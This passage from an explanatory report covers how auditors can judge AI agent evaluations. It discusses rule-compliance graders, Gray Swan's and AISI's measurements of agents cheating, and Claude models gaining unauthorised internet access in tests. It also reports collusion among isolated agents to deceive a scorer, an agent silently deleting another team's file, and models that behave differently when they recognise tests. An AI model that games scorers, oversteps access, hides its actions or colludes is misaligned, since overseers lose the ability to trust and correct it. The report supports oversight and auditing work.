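The team tested AgentPex on 424 records of three older models handling customer service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome in 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%). In that figure, a stray opinion counts as much as a security failure. An auditor would probably care more about seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check than about all 449 of Claude's badly formatted messages.

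Conduct also predicted outcomes only weakly. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the score for following rules on output separated failed runs from successful ones. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the worse score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A company that needs both a correct result and a proper procedure therefore has to test both.

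There is little evidence that AgentPex grades correctly. People checked 13 of the violations it had flagged and confirmed all of them, but a sample this small is compatible with up to about 21% of its flags being false alarms. The checkers could also see the tool's verdict, which may have encouraged them to agree. They examined only two records that the tool had passed, far too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

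The team also did not measure whether the model would give the same scores if it graded a record again. Each evaluation cost about two cents, so five repeats would cost about ten cents per record, and an auditor could afford to run them on a large sample.

### What the Gray Swan cheating rates support

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores for the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

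*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

A program can confirm that the file is gone and that the agent filed no report. Calling this cheating also requires judging whether the agent should have known the file was off limits. Faisal doesn't say who or what makes that judgment, so an auditor would have to ask Gray Swan how it grades the runs and how often its grades match those of independent human graders.

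In a comparable case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. According to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI tested the monitor on cases that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

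AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. This definition overlaps with Gray Swan's, but the two differ enough that an auditor shouldn't compare the two sets of rates directly.

Faisal describes 0.8% as a share of scenarios, but it must be a share of runs, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. He reports five repeats of each variant. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have had more than five runs.

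Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The Gray Swan scores support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than Opus 5.5 in these scenarios, since the gap is much too large to be chance. They are weaker evidence that Opus 5.5 would meet a limit of, say, 5%. Its score is below that, but the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

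An average can also hide where the risk lies. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company could avoid the first problem by keeping the model away from that kind of task, but this wouldn't prevent the second. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so an auditor can look for such patterns.

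These figures don't predict how often a model will cheat at a particular company, whose tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to do so. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios resemble their own work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

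The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the result to higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research from August, which Faisal cites, offers some support for this, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason for concern, but an auditor cannot use this research to convert 4.1% into a probability of serious harm.

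### Facts and judgments about a real incident

Sometimes a test produces evidence about real behaviour by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during AISI's own tests, in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

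Anthropic's account of the incidents combines facts that logs can establish with interpretations of those facts.

| Finding | Kind of finding | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| A model entered an outside system | Logged fact | Network records from both sides |
| The test environment had internet access | Logged fact | Its settings at the time |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | Logged fact for the actions, some judgment for "unauthorised" | The logs and the limits the testers had set |
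| The incidents reflect a failure of operational security | Judgment | The precautions in place and what a careful tester would have added |
| The models engaged in motivated reasoning | Judgment | The full record, including what the models had seen before they acted |
| The models were willing to take harmful actions for a narrow task | Judgment | The harm they risked and whether they had reason to expect it |

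Two competent reviewers could agree on every logged fact and still disagree about whether a model was misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developers' intentions. One reviewer might argue that a model told to attack a simulated network did what its testers asked. Anthropic took the stricter view that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already identified two faults in August, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

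Anthropic was judging its own models, so an independent review would be valuable. In August, it said it planned to work with METR on one. The reviewers would need the original logs, because a summary that left out a warning sign would make a model's mistake look more innocent.

The finding of no concealment applies only to those four cases. It doesn't cover a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test, which Stokel-Walker reports on in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Even if the four cases were a random sample, finding no concealment in them would be compatible with concealment in about half of all such incidents.

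Other cases give some reason to trust the logs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. But an agent that had done either would be much less likely to appear on such a list, so an auditor should keep copies of the logs where the agent can't change them.

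### AI as a reviewer of AI

Developers produce far more test records than people can read, so they use models to grade and review other models. Anthropic also asks Claude to review the company's arguments, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of an assessment of the risks from misaligned models. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report. Anthropic could veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

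Models still have trouble with judgments that have no exact answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so its true rate could be no better than chance. The test also used only pairs on which researchers felt confident, and a real audit would include harder choices.

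The case for AI reviewers is that imperfect ones are still useful, provided they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, two models each fail to flag 20 of every 100 missing controls. If the models came from different companies, only about eight of those controls would be missed by both. A second model is cheap and can read every record, while a person might read one in a thousand.

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

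That discovery supports using several methods more strongly than the 78% figure does. The figure measures Fable 5's agreement with another model, so a harmful conversation that the classifier missed doesn't lower Fable 5's score. Only people reading a random sample of conversations could show how much misuse both missed.

In the AgentPex study, Sharma and colleagues asked two other models whether the extracted rules were faithful to the agents' instructions and whether any instructions were missing. The models agreed with people on 98.3% of faithfulness judgments and roughly 90% of judgments about missing instructions. However, people had judged nine of the ten sampled instructions to be present, so a model that always answered "present" would also have scored 90% on that question. The test needed more faulty examples to show that the models could catch errors.

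Anthropic advises people who build evaluations to compare AI graders with human experts and report the agreement. It also advises them to consider grading with a different model from the one under test, and to read a sample of the records by hand. Using a different model avoids self-grading, but the two models may still share blind spots. Comparing the grader with experts on a test that includes planted errors would give the auditor a measured error rate.

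Reviewers also have to be independent of the agents they review. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

A developer can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer the record and the rules but no other reviewer's verdict, and by keeping reviewers off the channels that the working agents use. An auditor can check both by looking at access settings and message logs, without deciding whether any review was right.

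### When a model can tell it is being tested

A test supports a conclusion about real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test runs as tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5% of the others. The measured cheating rate is 1% (0.2 × 5%). If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will cheat in 5% of real tasks, five times the measured rate. Running the same test more times would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

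The error can also go the other way. When a task looks like an exercise, a model may take risks that it would avoid if people seemed to be in danger. An auditor can't simply add a safety margin to the test score, because the direction of the error is unknown.

More realistic tests help, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make sure evaluations are valid for real conditions. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For example, the auditor could state that a conclusion depends on the model behaving similarly in tests and in use, then compare the test results with records of real work.

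Those records are better evidence about common behaviour than about rare disasters. If a monitor reliably detected cheating and found none in 10,000 randomly chosen real tasks, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could cheat in about 300 of them. The auditor would have to judge how much harm one of those cases might do.
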